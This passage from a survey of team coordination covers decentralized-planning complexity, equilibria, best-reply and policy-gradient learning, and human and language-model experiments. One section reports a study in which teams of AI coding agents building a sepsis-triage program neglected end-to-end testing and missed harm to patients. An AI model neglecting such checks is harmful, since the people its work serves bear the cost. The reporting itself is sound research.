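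Chu and Halpern report that finding a joint policy within a fixed fraction of the best is also NP-complete. Finding the best joint policy stays NP-complete even if each player can always narrow the situation down to three possibilities.

The problem is harder still when the game lasts for many steps. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which dates from 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied teams whose members share a reward but receive separate observations. The planner knows the full model, the game lasts for a fixed number of steps smaller than the number of states, and each player's policy can depend on everything that player has observed. For two or more players, deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given total reward is NEXP-complete. Informally, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. No polynomial-time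 algorithm exists, whether or not P = NP, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each player learns the coordinates of one square on a large grid, one bit at a time, and then chooses a tile for that square. If the players have the same square, they must choose the same tile; if they have neighbouring squares, the tiles must be compatible. They get 0 if they obey these rules and −1 otherwise. Because neither player knows which square the other has, they can be sure of getting 0 only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has over a million squares, but 40 random steps are enough to specify two of them.

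The two complexity results differ mainly in how they measure problem size. Chu and Halpern count the nodes of the game tree, while Bernstein and colleagues start from a compact list of states and transition probabilities, which may describe an exponentially larger tree. With two actions and two observations per step, one player has about 2 million deterministic policies over three steps and a 103-digit number of them over five.

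The problem remains hard even if the players could work out the state by pooling their observations. The 2000 paper proved that this version is NEXP-complete for three or more players, and Garrido-Merchán credits a 2002 paper by the same researchers with extending the hardness result to two. The problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete, if each player fully observes its own part of the state, the players don't affect each other's transitions or observations, and only the reward connects them. If the players can share all their observations at every step, they can again plan as a single decision-maker.

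A team can also plan as one decision-maker using only information already public. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) describes this method, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed. An imaginary coordinator sees the public information and gives each player a complete rule for turning private observations into actions. Every player can run a copy of the coordinator, so they need no further communication. The method finds an optimal joint policy, but the coordinator has to choose among all combinations of rules. The rescuers have 16 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of private observations. Finding a joint policy within a small margin of the optimum is also NEXP-complete, so approximation does not remove the difficulty in general.

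### Person-by-person optimality

Because the best joint policy can be hard to find, planners often look for one that meets a weaker condition. In team theory, a joint policy is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only their own policy. Sokota points out that this is the same as being a Nash equilibrium. Finding any equilibrium of a team is a different problem from finding the best one.

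A planner can reach a person-by-person optimum by improving one player's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. The process must stop because each change raises the shared return and there are finitely many deterministic joint policies. However, it may stop far below the team optimum. In the two-room game, it stops immediately if both players' initial policies are to stay.

*Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) shows how a fixed ordering of players can remove a poor equilibrium. In its example, three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team gets 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. No player gains by being the only one to switch from either outcome. Suppose instead that player 2 sees and copies player 1's choice, and player 3 sees and copies player 2's. If player 1 then switches from 1 to 0, the others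 follow and the payoff rises from 1.2 to 2, so the poor outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

When players choose in order, they have to see the right earlier choices. If players 1 and 3 choose separately and only player 2 sees their choices, the team can still get stuck at 1.2. Ding and colleagues prove that it is enough for each player to see the choices of earlier players who interact directly with that player or with anyone later in the order. In sparse networks, these can be far fewer than all the earlier players.

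Radner found conditions in 1962 under which a person-by-person optimum is always the global optimum:

- The team is static, so no member's action affects what another member observes.
- The actions are continuous quantities.
- In every situation, the payoff is differentiable and strictly concave in all the members' actions taken together.
- Technical conditions keep the expected payoff and its derivatives finite.

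At a person-by-person optimum in the interior of the policy space, a small change by any one member has no first-order effect on the expected payoff. Since the payoff is differentiable, the first-order effect of simultaneous changes by several members is the sum of their separate effects, which is also zero. If the payoff is concave in the joint policy, it follows that no other joint policy has a higher expected payoff.

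Each part of the payoff condition is necessary. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and each receive x + y − 3|x − y|. This payoff is concave but not differentiable where x = y. At (0, 0), raising only one number lowers the payoff, but raising both to 1 increases it from 0 to 2. Concavity in each player's action separately is also not enough. If the payoff is 4xy − x² − y², neither player can improve on (0, 0) by changing only their own number, but (1, 1) again gives 2.

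The two-room game does not meet Radner's conditions. Letting each player choose a probability of moving makes the actions continuous, but the return is still not concave. If both players move with probability 0.1 at each step, their return from room one is about 9.9. A concave function that equals 10 when both always stay and 27 when both always move would be at least 11.7 there.

When the conditions hold, planning can be very simple. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* explains that Radner showed some optimal policy is linear if all the random quantities are Gaussian and the payoff is quadratic, whereas Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that team decision problems in general are NP-hard.

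Suppose a hidden quantity X has mean 0 and variance 1. Two members each see X plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, choose actions u₁ and u₂, and receive −(X − u₁ − u₂)² − u₁² − u₂². Each member's action is a times their reading. Given a reading y, a member expects X to be y/2 and the other member's action to be ay/2. Setting the derivative of the expected payoff to zero gives 1/2 − 2a − a/2 = 0, so a = 1/5. This shows only that neither member can improve the payoff by changing policy alone, but Radner's theorem guarantees that no other joint policy does better.

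### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 Witsenhausen published a small problem that keeps the Gaussian noise and quadratic payoff but is not static. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, set it out in costs, which become these rewards:

1. Chance draws a number x₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Player 1 sees x₀ and adds u₁ to it, giving x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
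3. Player 2 sees x₁ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, and chooses u₂.
4. Both players receive −k²u₁² − (x₁ − u₂)², where k is a positive constant.

Player 1 can change the number, which lowers the team's payoff, and player 2 has to guess the result. In the classic case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2. The best linear policies give an expected payoff of about −0.96. If player 1 instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, player 2 can nearly always tell which value it is, because the two values are 10 apart and the noise is small. Player 1's changes lower the expected payoff by about 0.404 and player 2's errors lower it by almost nothing, so the total is about −0.404.

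The best linear pair is still person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither player can improve the result alone, even though together they could reduce their losses by more than half. If player 2's policy is linear, player 1 faces a quadratic problem for each value of x₀, and the solution is linear in x₀. If player 1's policy is linear, x₁ is normally distributed, so player 2's best guess of x₁ is linear in what it sees.

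Radner's theorem does not apply because player 1's action changes what player 2 sees, so player 1 can use it as a signal. Lu and Li cite a result by Ho and Chu that linear policies are still optimal in teams with Gaussian noise and quadratic payoffs if, whenever one member's action affects another's observation, the second member also knows what the first knew. Witsenhausen's problem does not meet this condition because player 2 does not know x₀. Bansal and Başar proved that linear policies are also optimal in a related family of problems if the payoff has no term that multiplies the two players' actions together, but Witsenhausen's payoff includes (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)², which produces such a term when expanded.

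According to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025), researchers have also successfully applied static team theory to problems in which players share their information after a one-step delay, but extending it to longer delays remains a challenge.

For Witsenhausen's own problem, Lu and Li found exactly when linear policies are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only when k is at least

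(2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q is the solution between 0 and 1 of σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

With σ = 5, this threshold is about 1.98, so the classic value k = 0.2 is well inside the nonlinear region. Below the threshold, every optimal policy for player 1 is so irregular that no finite formula made from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can describe it exactly. Lu and Li's result does not rule out simple policies that come close to the optimum, and Grover, Park and Sahai had already found strategies whose cost is within a constant factor of it for all k and σ.

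## Predicting where players settle when each improves alone

Without a central planner, each player can still improve its own policy. A player has a reason to keep changing its policy until that policy is a best reply to the others' policies, so the players can settle only at an equilibrium.

A team-optimal policy is always an equilibrium, because a player who changes policy alone produces another joint policy, and no joint policy gives that player a higher payoff.

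Even in a team, other equilibria can be far worse, and nearly as bad as the worst joint policy. In the two-by-two game that Yongacoglu and colleagues use, matching choices give a reward of −a or a per step, and a mismatch gives −a − 1. The returns of the two equilibria differ by 2a/(1 − γ), which has no upper limit. This is partly because a larger a stretches all the rewards. But the gap also grows as a share of the range between the game's best and worst returns, which is (2a + 1)/(1 − γ). The poor equilibrium falls short of the best return by 2a/(2a + 1) of that range, or about 95% when a is 10.

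### Best-reply dynamics

The simplest model of players who improve alone is best-reply dynamics, in which players repeatedly switch to a best reply to the others' current policies. It assumes that each player knows the game and these policies, and so can solve its own Markov decision process.

Suppose that in the two-room game player 1 always moves and player 2 always stays, so both earn 0. If player 2 updates first, it switches to moving and both earn 27. If player 1 updates first, it switches to staying and both earn 10. If they update at the same time, they swap policies, remain mismatched, and can keep swapping forever.

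The players could avoid this by agreeing on who updates when. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, describe a process that needs no such agreement. A player already using a best reply keeps it. Any other player keeps its old policy with probability λ, called its inertia, and otherwise picks one of its best replies at random.

With λ = 1/2 for both players, a mismatch in the two-room game has four equally likely outcomes: only player 1 switches, only player 2 switches, both do, or neither does. The first two end the mismatch, so it lasts two rounds on average. One of them leads to 27 and the other to 10, so inertia gets the players to an equilibrium, but with only an even chance that it is the good one. The odds would be the same if the reward in room two were 300 per step, because a best reply depends only on which policy is better, not by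 how much.

Inertia works in any weakly acyclic game. Arslan and Yüksel call a best reply strict if it improves on the player's current policy from at least one state. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of strict best replies by one player at a time ends at a deterministic equilibrium. The game may contain cycles, as long as some sequence of strict best replies leads out of each one.

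Every team game is weakly acyclic. When players switch to strict best replies one at a time, each switch raises the shared return, so the process must end at an equilibrium. The search for a person-by-person optimum works the same way.

To see why inertia is enough, let L be the number of switches the players need to reach an equilibrium from the worst starting point. From any joint policy, the probability is at least some p > 0 that over the next L rounds the right players switch to the right policies while the others stay put. The chance that they have not reached an equilibrium after mL rounds is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero, though perhaps slowly. If ten players all want to switch and each has an inertia of 1/2, the chance that one particular player switches alone is 1 in 1,024.

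A longer memory does not guarantee convergence. In fictitious play, each player replies to the average of what the others have done so far. Arslan and Yüksel cite a proof that one version fails to converge in a game with two players, two states and two actions each.

### A common interest that best replies never find

Yongacoglu and colleagues give a three-by-three game that is common-interest but not weakly acyclic. From four of its nine cells, best replies cycle and never reach the cell where both players receive 20.

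Inertia slows the cycle here but does not stop it. In each of the four cells, one player is already using a best reply, and the other has exactly one best reply, which leads to the next cell. With equal inertia, the row player averages 12.5 and the column player 15, although both could get 20.

The outcome depends on where the players start. From any of the four cells that pay 0, they reach the best cell if one particular player switches alone, enter the circle if the other switches alone, and move to another cell that pays 0 if both switch. With equal inertia, players who start in these cells reach the best cell half the time. If all nine cells are equally likely starting points, the players reach the best cell one time in three and otherwise circle forever.

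The players can leave the circle only if one accepts a payoff of 0 until the other follows, or if both switch at once. Best replies never lead to either. Learning rules that escape the circle do so by having dissatisfied players try policies at random.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Best-reply dynamics need a starting point, and Harsanyi and Selten proposed two criteria for predicting which equilibrium players will choose when they have no history of play. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to a partner who picks either action with equal probability.

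The two criteria disagree in the Stag Hunt, with its payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Against a partner who chooses at random,

- hunting the stag earns 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2;
- hunting hares earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

Hunting the stag together is payoff-dominant, and hunting hares is risk-dominant. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, hunting it too gives a higher expected payoff only when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3. Hunting the stag is therefore better only if the partner hunts hares less than a third of the time. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, call this third the size of the stag's basin of attraction.

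The random partner is a realistic case for machine learning. Christianos and colleagues point out that policies are almost uniform when training starts, so each learner first finds that hunting hares earns a higher reward. As it hunts hares more often, its partner's expected reward from hunting the stag falls.

In the two-room game, the criteria agree. If the partner chooses "always move" or "always stay" with equal probability, moving is worth 13.5 on average and staying 5. If the partner instead randomises at every step, moving is the better policy as long as the partner moves more than about 5% of the time. Players who begin at random should therefore find room two. The players at risk of settling in the poor equilibrium are mainly those who already stay nearly all the time.

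In a symmetric two-player team with two actions, a mismatch gives both players the same payoff whichever of them chose which action, so the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant. A third action can reverse this. Suppose that matching on A gives both players 4, matching on B gives 2, pairing A with C gives −10, and every other combination gives 0. Against a partner who picks each action with equal probability, A earns −2 on average and B earns about 0.67.

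Occasional mistakes can also favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán lists its selection by noisy independent learners as one way learning can fall short of planning. Suppose 20 people play the Stag Hunt with random partners, and each chooses the best response to what the group did in the last round. If all hunt the stag, 7 simultaneous mistakes make hares the better choice, but if all hunt hares, it takes 14 to make the stag better. The group therefore spends far more time hunting hares in the long run, though a switch from stag to hares can take a very long time. If each person errs 1% of the time, 7 mistakes coincide about once in 1.5 billion rounds.

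*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that attitudes to risk can change the prediction. In its example, the first action earns 4 against itself and 0 against the second, while the second earns 3 against itself and 2 against the first. Against a partner who picks each action with equal probability, the first action averages 2 and the second 2.5. In large populations, sufficiently risk-averse players settle on the second action, and sufficiently risk-seeking players settle on the first, which is better for everyone. The entropic value of a gamble is (1/β) log E[e^(β × payoff)], where a positive β means a taste for risk. Against the same random partner, the first action has the higher entropic value once β exceeds about 0.28.

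### Aumann and Sorin's theorem

Players who look ahead might accept a loss now to draw a partner towards the better equilibrium. In Aumann and Sorin's theorem on repeated common-interest games, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton with bounded recall, meaning a short memory. This doubt brings every equilibrium without randomisation close to the best outcome.

In the Stag Hunt, a small doubt about whether a partner will keep hunting hares can be enough to make a player try the stag. Suppose two players are hunting hares with 100 rounds left, and one hunts the stag alone for 5 rounds as a signal, losing 2 per round, or 10 in total. If the partner then joins in, the player gains 2 in each of the remaining 95 rounds, or 190, so the signal is worth sending if the partner has more than about a 5% chance of responding. Bounded recall matters because a partner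 who never forgot could punish the first departure from the old pattern forever.

The theorem does not help the players who circle in the three-by-three game, because they respond only to each other's current actions and so never accept a lower payoff to send a signal. It also does not describe how players would reach one of its equilibria, or cover games in which the state changes.

### What human players do

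Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, began a long series of experiments on the minimum-effort game, in which the lowest effort anyone makes limits what everyone can earn. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes the subjects in such experiments as uncertain only about each other's choices, so ignorance of the payoffs cannot explain their failures to coordinate.

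*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a version of the minimum-effort game with ten language-model agents. Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If all choose the same effort, an agent that raises its effort alone loses 1 per unit, because the lowest effort doesn't change. An agent that lowers its effort alone also loses 1 per unit, because twice the lowest effort falls by 2 while its own effort falls by only 1. All 11 common efforts are therefore equilibria, with payoffs from 0 to 10 per agent. The game is common-interest because every agent does best only when all choose 10.

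The best equilibrium becomes more fragile as the group grows. Suppose that each of the others independently chooses 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Choosing 10 beats choosing 0 only if the probability that all the others choose 10 is more than half. This requires q to exceed 0.5 with one partner and about 0.926 with nine.

People tend to end up at low effort. *Cooperative Profiles* reports that human groups converge to a mean effort of about 3 to 4 within 5 to 10 rounds, citing Van Huyck and colleagues and a later review. Dal Bó and colleagues summarise the same line of experiments more starkly, saying that behaviour quickly settles on the minimum.

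The evidence from the Stag Hunt is more mixed. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight experiments, with 970 subjects, 90 sessions and 18 payoff combinations. Subjects could not communicate before playing and did not keep a fixed partner. In the games where stag's basin of attraction was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of subjects hunting stag in round 8 ranged from 0 to 90%. In some sessions everyone hunted stag even though hunting hare was risk-dominant.

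Basin size predicted behaviour better than the risk-dominance rule. In round 8, a 0.1 increase in basin size was associated with about 18 percentage points more stag hunting, compared with only about 3 points in round 1. Once Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for basin size, whether stag was risk-dominant made no clear difference in round 8. Experience therefore seems to amplify the effect of the risk that a partner will not cooperate, with no jump when the basin passes one half.

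They also ran a new experiment in which subjects played 16 Stag Hunts with different payoffs in every round. Subjects again hunted stag more often when the basin was larger, but for basins of intermediate size the rate was lower than in the earlier experiments, so payoffs alone evidently do not determine what people do. Some sessions paid subjects in lottery tickets, which was meant to make them risk-neutral, but this did not change their choices. This is evidence against explaining human coordination failures by attitudes to risk, as the entropic theory would.

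### Language-model agents and other kinds of team failure

Language models also vary in how well they coordinate. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on games with several equilibria and compared them with a human panel. Dense models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, coordinated in 17–33% of pairings. The open-weight GPT-OSS models coordinated in 44–56%, similar to the human panel's 47–53%, and like the people, they tended to favour equilibria that were better for both players. Some of the games had no such equilibrium because each one favoured a different player, so a failure to coordinate in those games doesn't show that the players overlooked a common interest.

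To identify a poor equilibrium, it helps to ask what would happen if one player changed and what would happen if all did.

| Situation | One player changes alone | All change together |
|---|---|---|
| Poor equilibrium: both stay in room one | That player does worse | All do better, and nobody wants to go back |
| Cycling: both keep swapping policies | That player does better | The mismatch continues |
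| Conflicting incentives: both defect in the prisoner's dilemma | That player does worse | All do better, but each wants to go back |
| Neglected task: nobody checks the shared work | The team does better | The team may do better, with duplicated effort |

A small change in costs can turn a game with a poor equilibrium into one where the agents' incentives conflict. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each of two agents either makes a query, at a cost of 0.10, or works locally. Each nets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. If only one queries, that agent gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Both querying and both working locally are equilibria, but querying is the better choice only if the partner queries with a probability above 0.90. If a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents still prefer both querying to both working locally, but each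 would rather let the other query alone. Showing the agents that they share an interest could help when a query costs 0.10, but would not be enough in this higher range.

Coordination can also break down because agents receive false reports. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language models playing a Stag Hunt with corrupted communication, therefore records each agent's original choice separately from the action that later agents see. It also notes that theories of noisy learning do not show that language models update their beliefs this way.

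The clearest recent evidence of a neglected task comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. It used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other.

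On average, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility. The teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice harm to patients and to try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated advantage of a single agent from 24 points to 4.

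A controlled test of the mechanism would give firmer evidence than that estimate. Another language model labelled the behaviours from transcripts after seeing each run's final result, so hindsight could have exaggerated the link, although the model was instructed to quote evidence and not to reason backwards from the outcome.

The interventions give another reason to think that the teams were not stuck at a poor equilibrium. When the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to edit any file, the share of cases caught rose by an average of 26 points. In a poor equilibrium, one member acting differently would have made things worse. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment did not define a return for each agent, and catching more cases also raised costs. Group chats and mutual review, which might be expected to help agents coordinate,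 did not reliably close the gap. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked most consistently.

Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 for the other models. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

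## What gradient learning guarantees: local optima and Nash equilibria

A player who switches to a best reply replaces a whole policy at once. Most learning programs instead use policy gradient methods, which change a policy in small steps along the gradient of the return, the direction that raises the return fastest. Players who learn this way respond to how much they stand to gain, as well as to which policy is better. They can also stop at a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change can improve, even one made by several players at once.

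### The return in the two-room game

Suppose that in room one, player 1 moves with probability p at each step and player 2 moves with probability q. Both stay with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) and earn 1. Both move with probability pq and reach room two, which is worth 30. In every other case they earn nothing and remain where they are. The return V from room one therefore satisfies

V = (1 − p)(1 − q) + 0.9 [ (1 − pq)V + 30pq ],

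and solving for V gives

V(p, q) = [ (1 − p)(1 − q) + 27pq ] / [ 0.1 + 0.9pq ].

The formula agrees with the earlier values for deterministic policies. If both players use the same probability, the return first falls and then rises:

| p = q | 0 | 0.02 | 0.051 | 0.08 | 2/19 (about 0.105) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Return** | 10 | 9.68 | 9.49 | 9.64 | 10 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 27 |

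The return exceeds 10 only when 19pq is greater than p + q, which is impossible if neither probability is above 2/19. Always staying is therefore a local optimum with a return of 10. The return falls at first as p and q rise from zero because the players randomise independently. When each moves 5% of the time, both move in only 0.25% of steps and just one moves in 9.5%, so they lose the reward for staying 38 times as often as they reach room two.

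A planner who used one coin toss to choose both players' actions would avoid the mismatches. If both moved with probability x and both stayed otherwise, the return would be (1 + 26x)/(0.1 + 0.9x), which rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1.

To see where separate learners end up, we need the slope of the return in each player's own probability. For player 1 it is

∂V/∂p = (0.9q² + 1.9q − 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.9pq)²,

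and player 2's slope is the same with p and q exchanged. The sign of player 1's slope depends only on q. It is positive if q is above about 0.051 and negative if q is below it. If both probabilities start above 0.051, both rise to 1 and the players reach room two. If both start below it, both fall to 0.

If p starts above 0.051 and q below it, p falls while q rises, and the outcome depends on which crosses 0.051 first. When the steps are very small, the players learn to move if

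0.3(p² + pq + q²) + 0.95(p + q) > 0.1,

which is nearly the same as p + q being above 0.102. If both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, only about one pair in 190 learns to stay.

The initial return is a poor predictor of the outcome. Players who start at p = q = 0.06 earn about 9.5 at first, less than they would by always staying, but they learn to move and earn 27.

Gradient steps also do better than best replies when one player starts by always moving and the other by always staying. Best replies with equal inertia lead this pair to the good equilibrium only half the time. With gradient steps, the player who stays has a slope of 270 towards moving, while the other has a slope of only 10 towards staying, so both end up moving. Raising the reward in room two to 300 per step would also help, lowering the threshold from 0.051 to about 0.0004, although always staying would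 still be a local optimum.

### Why learning stops at equilibria

Always staying is a Nash equilibrium as well as a local optimum. More generally, every local optimum is a Nash equilibrium if the policies are tabular, meaning each player has a separate, freely adjustable probability for every action in every state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls a joint policy first-order stationary if no player can change its own policy in an allowed direction along which its return has a positive slope. The slope need not be zero. When both players always stay, each player's return has a slope of −10 with respect to its probability of not staying, but that probability is already 0 and cannot be lowered.

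If play visits every state with positive probability, the stationary joint policies are exactly the Nash equilibria. The argument is as follows:

1. Hold the other players' policies fixed, so that player i faces a Markov decision process.
2. The slope of player i's return in the probability of action a in state s is d(s)Q(s, a)/(1 − γ). Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that play spends in s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a once and then going back to the current policy.
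3. If the joint policy is stationary, no action in any state has a higher Q than the current policy's value there, because shifting probability to that action would raise the return.
4. In a Markov decision process, a policy that no single-step change can improve is optimal, so player i's policy is a best reply. The same is true of every other player.

*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves the same equivalence for general stochastic games. In the two-room game, the slope formula shows this equivalence. The slope in p has the same sign at every p when q is fixed, so a player who follows the gradient alone always reaches a best reply.

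The condition on visits matters because d(s) multiplies the slope. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, gives a team game in which player 1 first chooses between a safe room, worth 5, and a risky room. In the risky room, the players get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Suppose player 1 always chooses the safe room, and player 2 would pick each action in the risky room with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Player 1 can expect at most 5 from the risky room, so it has no reason to go there. Player 2's slope is zero because play never reaches the room where its choice matters. If some games started in the risky room, the players would have a reason to learn to match, and once they did, player 1 would have a reason to go there.

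The argument about stationary policies covers only changes by one player at a time. In a one-player game, this is enough to show that every stationary policy is globally optimal, because no other player's policy is held fixed. With two players, it shows only that each player's policy is a best reply to the other's.

Besides always moving and always staying, the two-room game has a third equilibrium, in which both players move with probability 0.051, each is indifferent between moving and staying, and the return is 9.49. This equilibrium is not a local optimum, because the return rises if both players slightly increase their probability of moving or if both slightly decrease it. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves more generally that, in Markov potential games whose potential is not constant, an equilibrium in which every player uses every action in every state is a saddle point of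 the potential, so a small disturbance can push learners away from it. It also proves that if any player who deviates from an equilibrium in these games does strictly worse, the equilibrium is a strict local maximum of the potential, and learners who start close enough will settle there.

Some papers use "locally optimal" in a weaker sense. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, study a central agent that sees only some of the other agents' states. They call a policy locally optimal if it is a Nash equilibrium within the set of policies that this limited information allows. The third equilibrium above would meet that definition, although a small joint change improves it.

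### Convergence in Markov potential games

In a Markov potential game, when all players follow the gradients of their own returns, they jointly perform gradient ascent on the potential Φ. Peshkin and colleagues had already proved this for teams, where Φ is the shared return. With small enough steps, Φ rises until its gradient is close to zero, and the joint policy is then close to an equilibrium.

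Leonardos and colleagues turn this into a bound on the number of steps. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. With exact gradients and a suitable step size, the players reach one within

T = 16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

steps, where n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any player has, and Φₘₐₓ a bound on the potential. D measures how much more often some policy visits a state than play starts there. Halving ε quadruples the bound. If the players estimate their gradients from sampled play, the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

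The theorem's constants are very conservative. With a discount factor of 0.9, dividing by (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies the bound by 100,000. In their own 2021 experiment, Leonardos and colleagues had eight agents repeatedly choose among four locations, using steps thousands of times larger than the theorem allows. All ten runs still reached the expected deterministic equilibrium.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* compares players who learn separately with a planner who runs gradient ascent on joint actions. The number of steps the planner needs grows with the product of the players' action counts, while the number separate learners need grows with the sum. For ten players with five actions each, the product is 9,765,625 and the sum is 50. But the planner's method provably finds a global optimum, while separate learning is guaranteed to find only an equilibrium.

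Later work has improved the convergence rates without changing the guarantee. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, reports that Sun and colleagues reduced the number of steps to the order of 1/ε, given exact evaluations and a clear enough gap between the best action and the rest. Etesami also bounds the average gain from deviating when players see only their own realised costs. If players hold their policies fixed while collecting data, the bound shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much play. If they update at every step, it shrinks as T^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 181 times as much play.

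Etesami's bounds also contain error terms that more play does not remove. One of these terms grows with how strongly a single player's action affects the next state, so the bounds are most informative in large games where each player has little influence. They are much less informative in the two-room game, where one player can decide whether the pair changes rooms. All these results measure how much a player could gain by changing policy alone, and that gain is zero for each player when both always stay.

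In games without a potential, learning may not converge. *Gradient play in stochastic games* notes that this can happen even with a single state. Etesami reports that Mazumdar and colleagues constructed games with linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs in which gradient learners may fail to converge to an equilibrium even when they start near one.

Learning can still converge in a game with no exact potential. When room two gives rewards of (3, 2), player 1 still learns to move if q is above 0.051, and player 2 learns to move if p is above about 0.092. As before, the players end up either always moving or always staying, unless they start exactly on the boundary between those two outcomes.

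### Policies that cannot treat each state separately

A neural network usually computes the action probabilities for every state from the same parameters. Changing a parameter to improve the policy in one state can make it worse in another, so step 3 of the argument about stationary policies no longer holds. The same problem arises when a player cannot tell two states apart.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example with one player and two states, left and right. Restated in rewards, the player receives −2 for changing state, −1 for staying on the left and 0 for staying on the right. The discount factor is 0.8, and play starts on the left with probability 0.6. The player must go right with the same probability θ in both states.

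Always going right is worth −1.2 on average, and no policy does better, even one that can treat the two states differently. Always going left is worth −5.4 but is a local optimum. If the player always goes left, one step to the right has these effects:

- From the left state, it changes the return from −5 to −6.8, because the player pays 2 to leave and another 2 to come back.
- From the right state, it changes the return from −6 to −4.8, because the player delays the cost of leaving.

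The player spends far more time on the left, so the loss there outweighs the gain on the right, and the slope in θ is negative. A tabular policy would escape in two stages. It would first learn to go right from the right state. Crossing from the left would then give a reward of −2 once and 0 afterwards, which is better than −5, so it would learn to cross as well.

The restricted player cannot take the first of these two steps, because going left from the left state and right from the right state requires two different probabilities. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a condition that rules out this kind of trap. The class of policies must be closed under policy improvement, meaning that if the player switches to the best single-step action in every state, the resulting policy is still in the class. It is not enough for the class to contain an optimal policy.

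DeWeese and Qu trace the problem to independent choices at each step. If θ rises slightly above 0, the chance of going right twice is of order θ², which has no effect on the slope at 0. The gradient therefore omits the benefit of going right several times in a row. From the left state, going right for four steps before reverting is worth about −4.46, which is already better than −5.

The two-room game has the same problem across players instead of steps. The probability that both players move is pq, which near (0, 0) is too small to affect the slope in either p or q. For a planner, separate players are a restricted policy class because they cannot randomise over joint actions.

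As a remedy, DeWeese and Qu draw a complete deterministic policy during training and follow it for k steps before drawing again. They prove that the result approaches the best deterministic policy in the class exponentially fast as k grows. For a team, each draw includes every player's policy, so the players could try "both move" together during training.

Peshkin and colleagues studied teams whose members have limited observations and a fixed amount of memory. They found that strict equilibria are still local optima for gradient learning, but some local optima are not equilibria. When a team is trained with neural networks, a flat learning curve therefore does not guarantee that each player has found a best reply.

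### Players who share one policy

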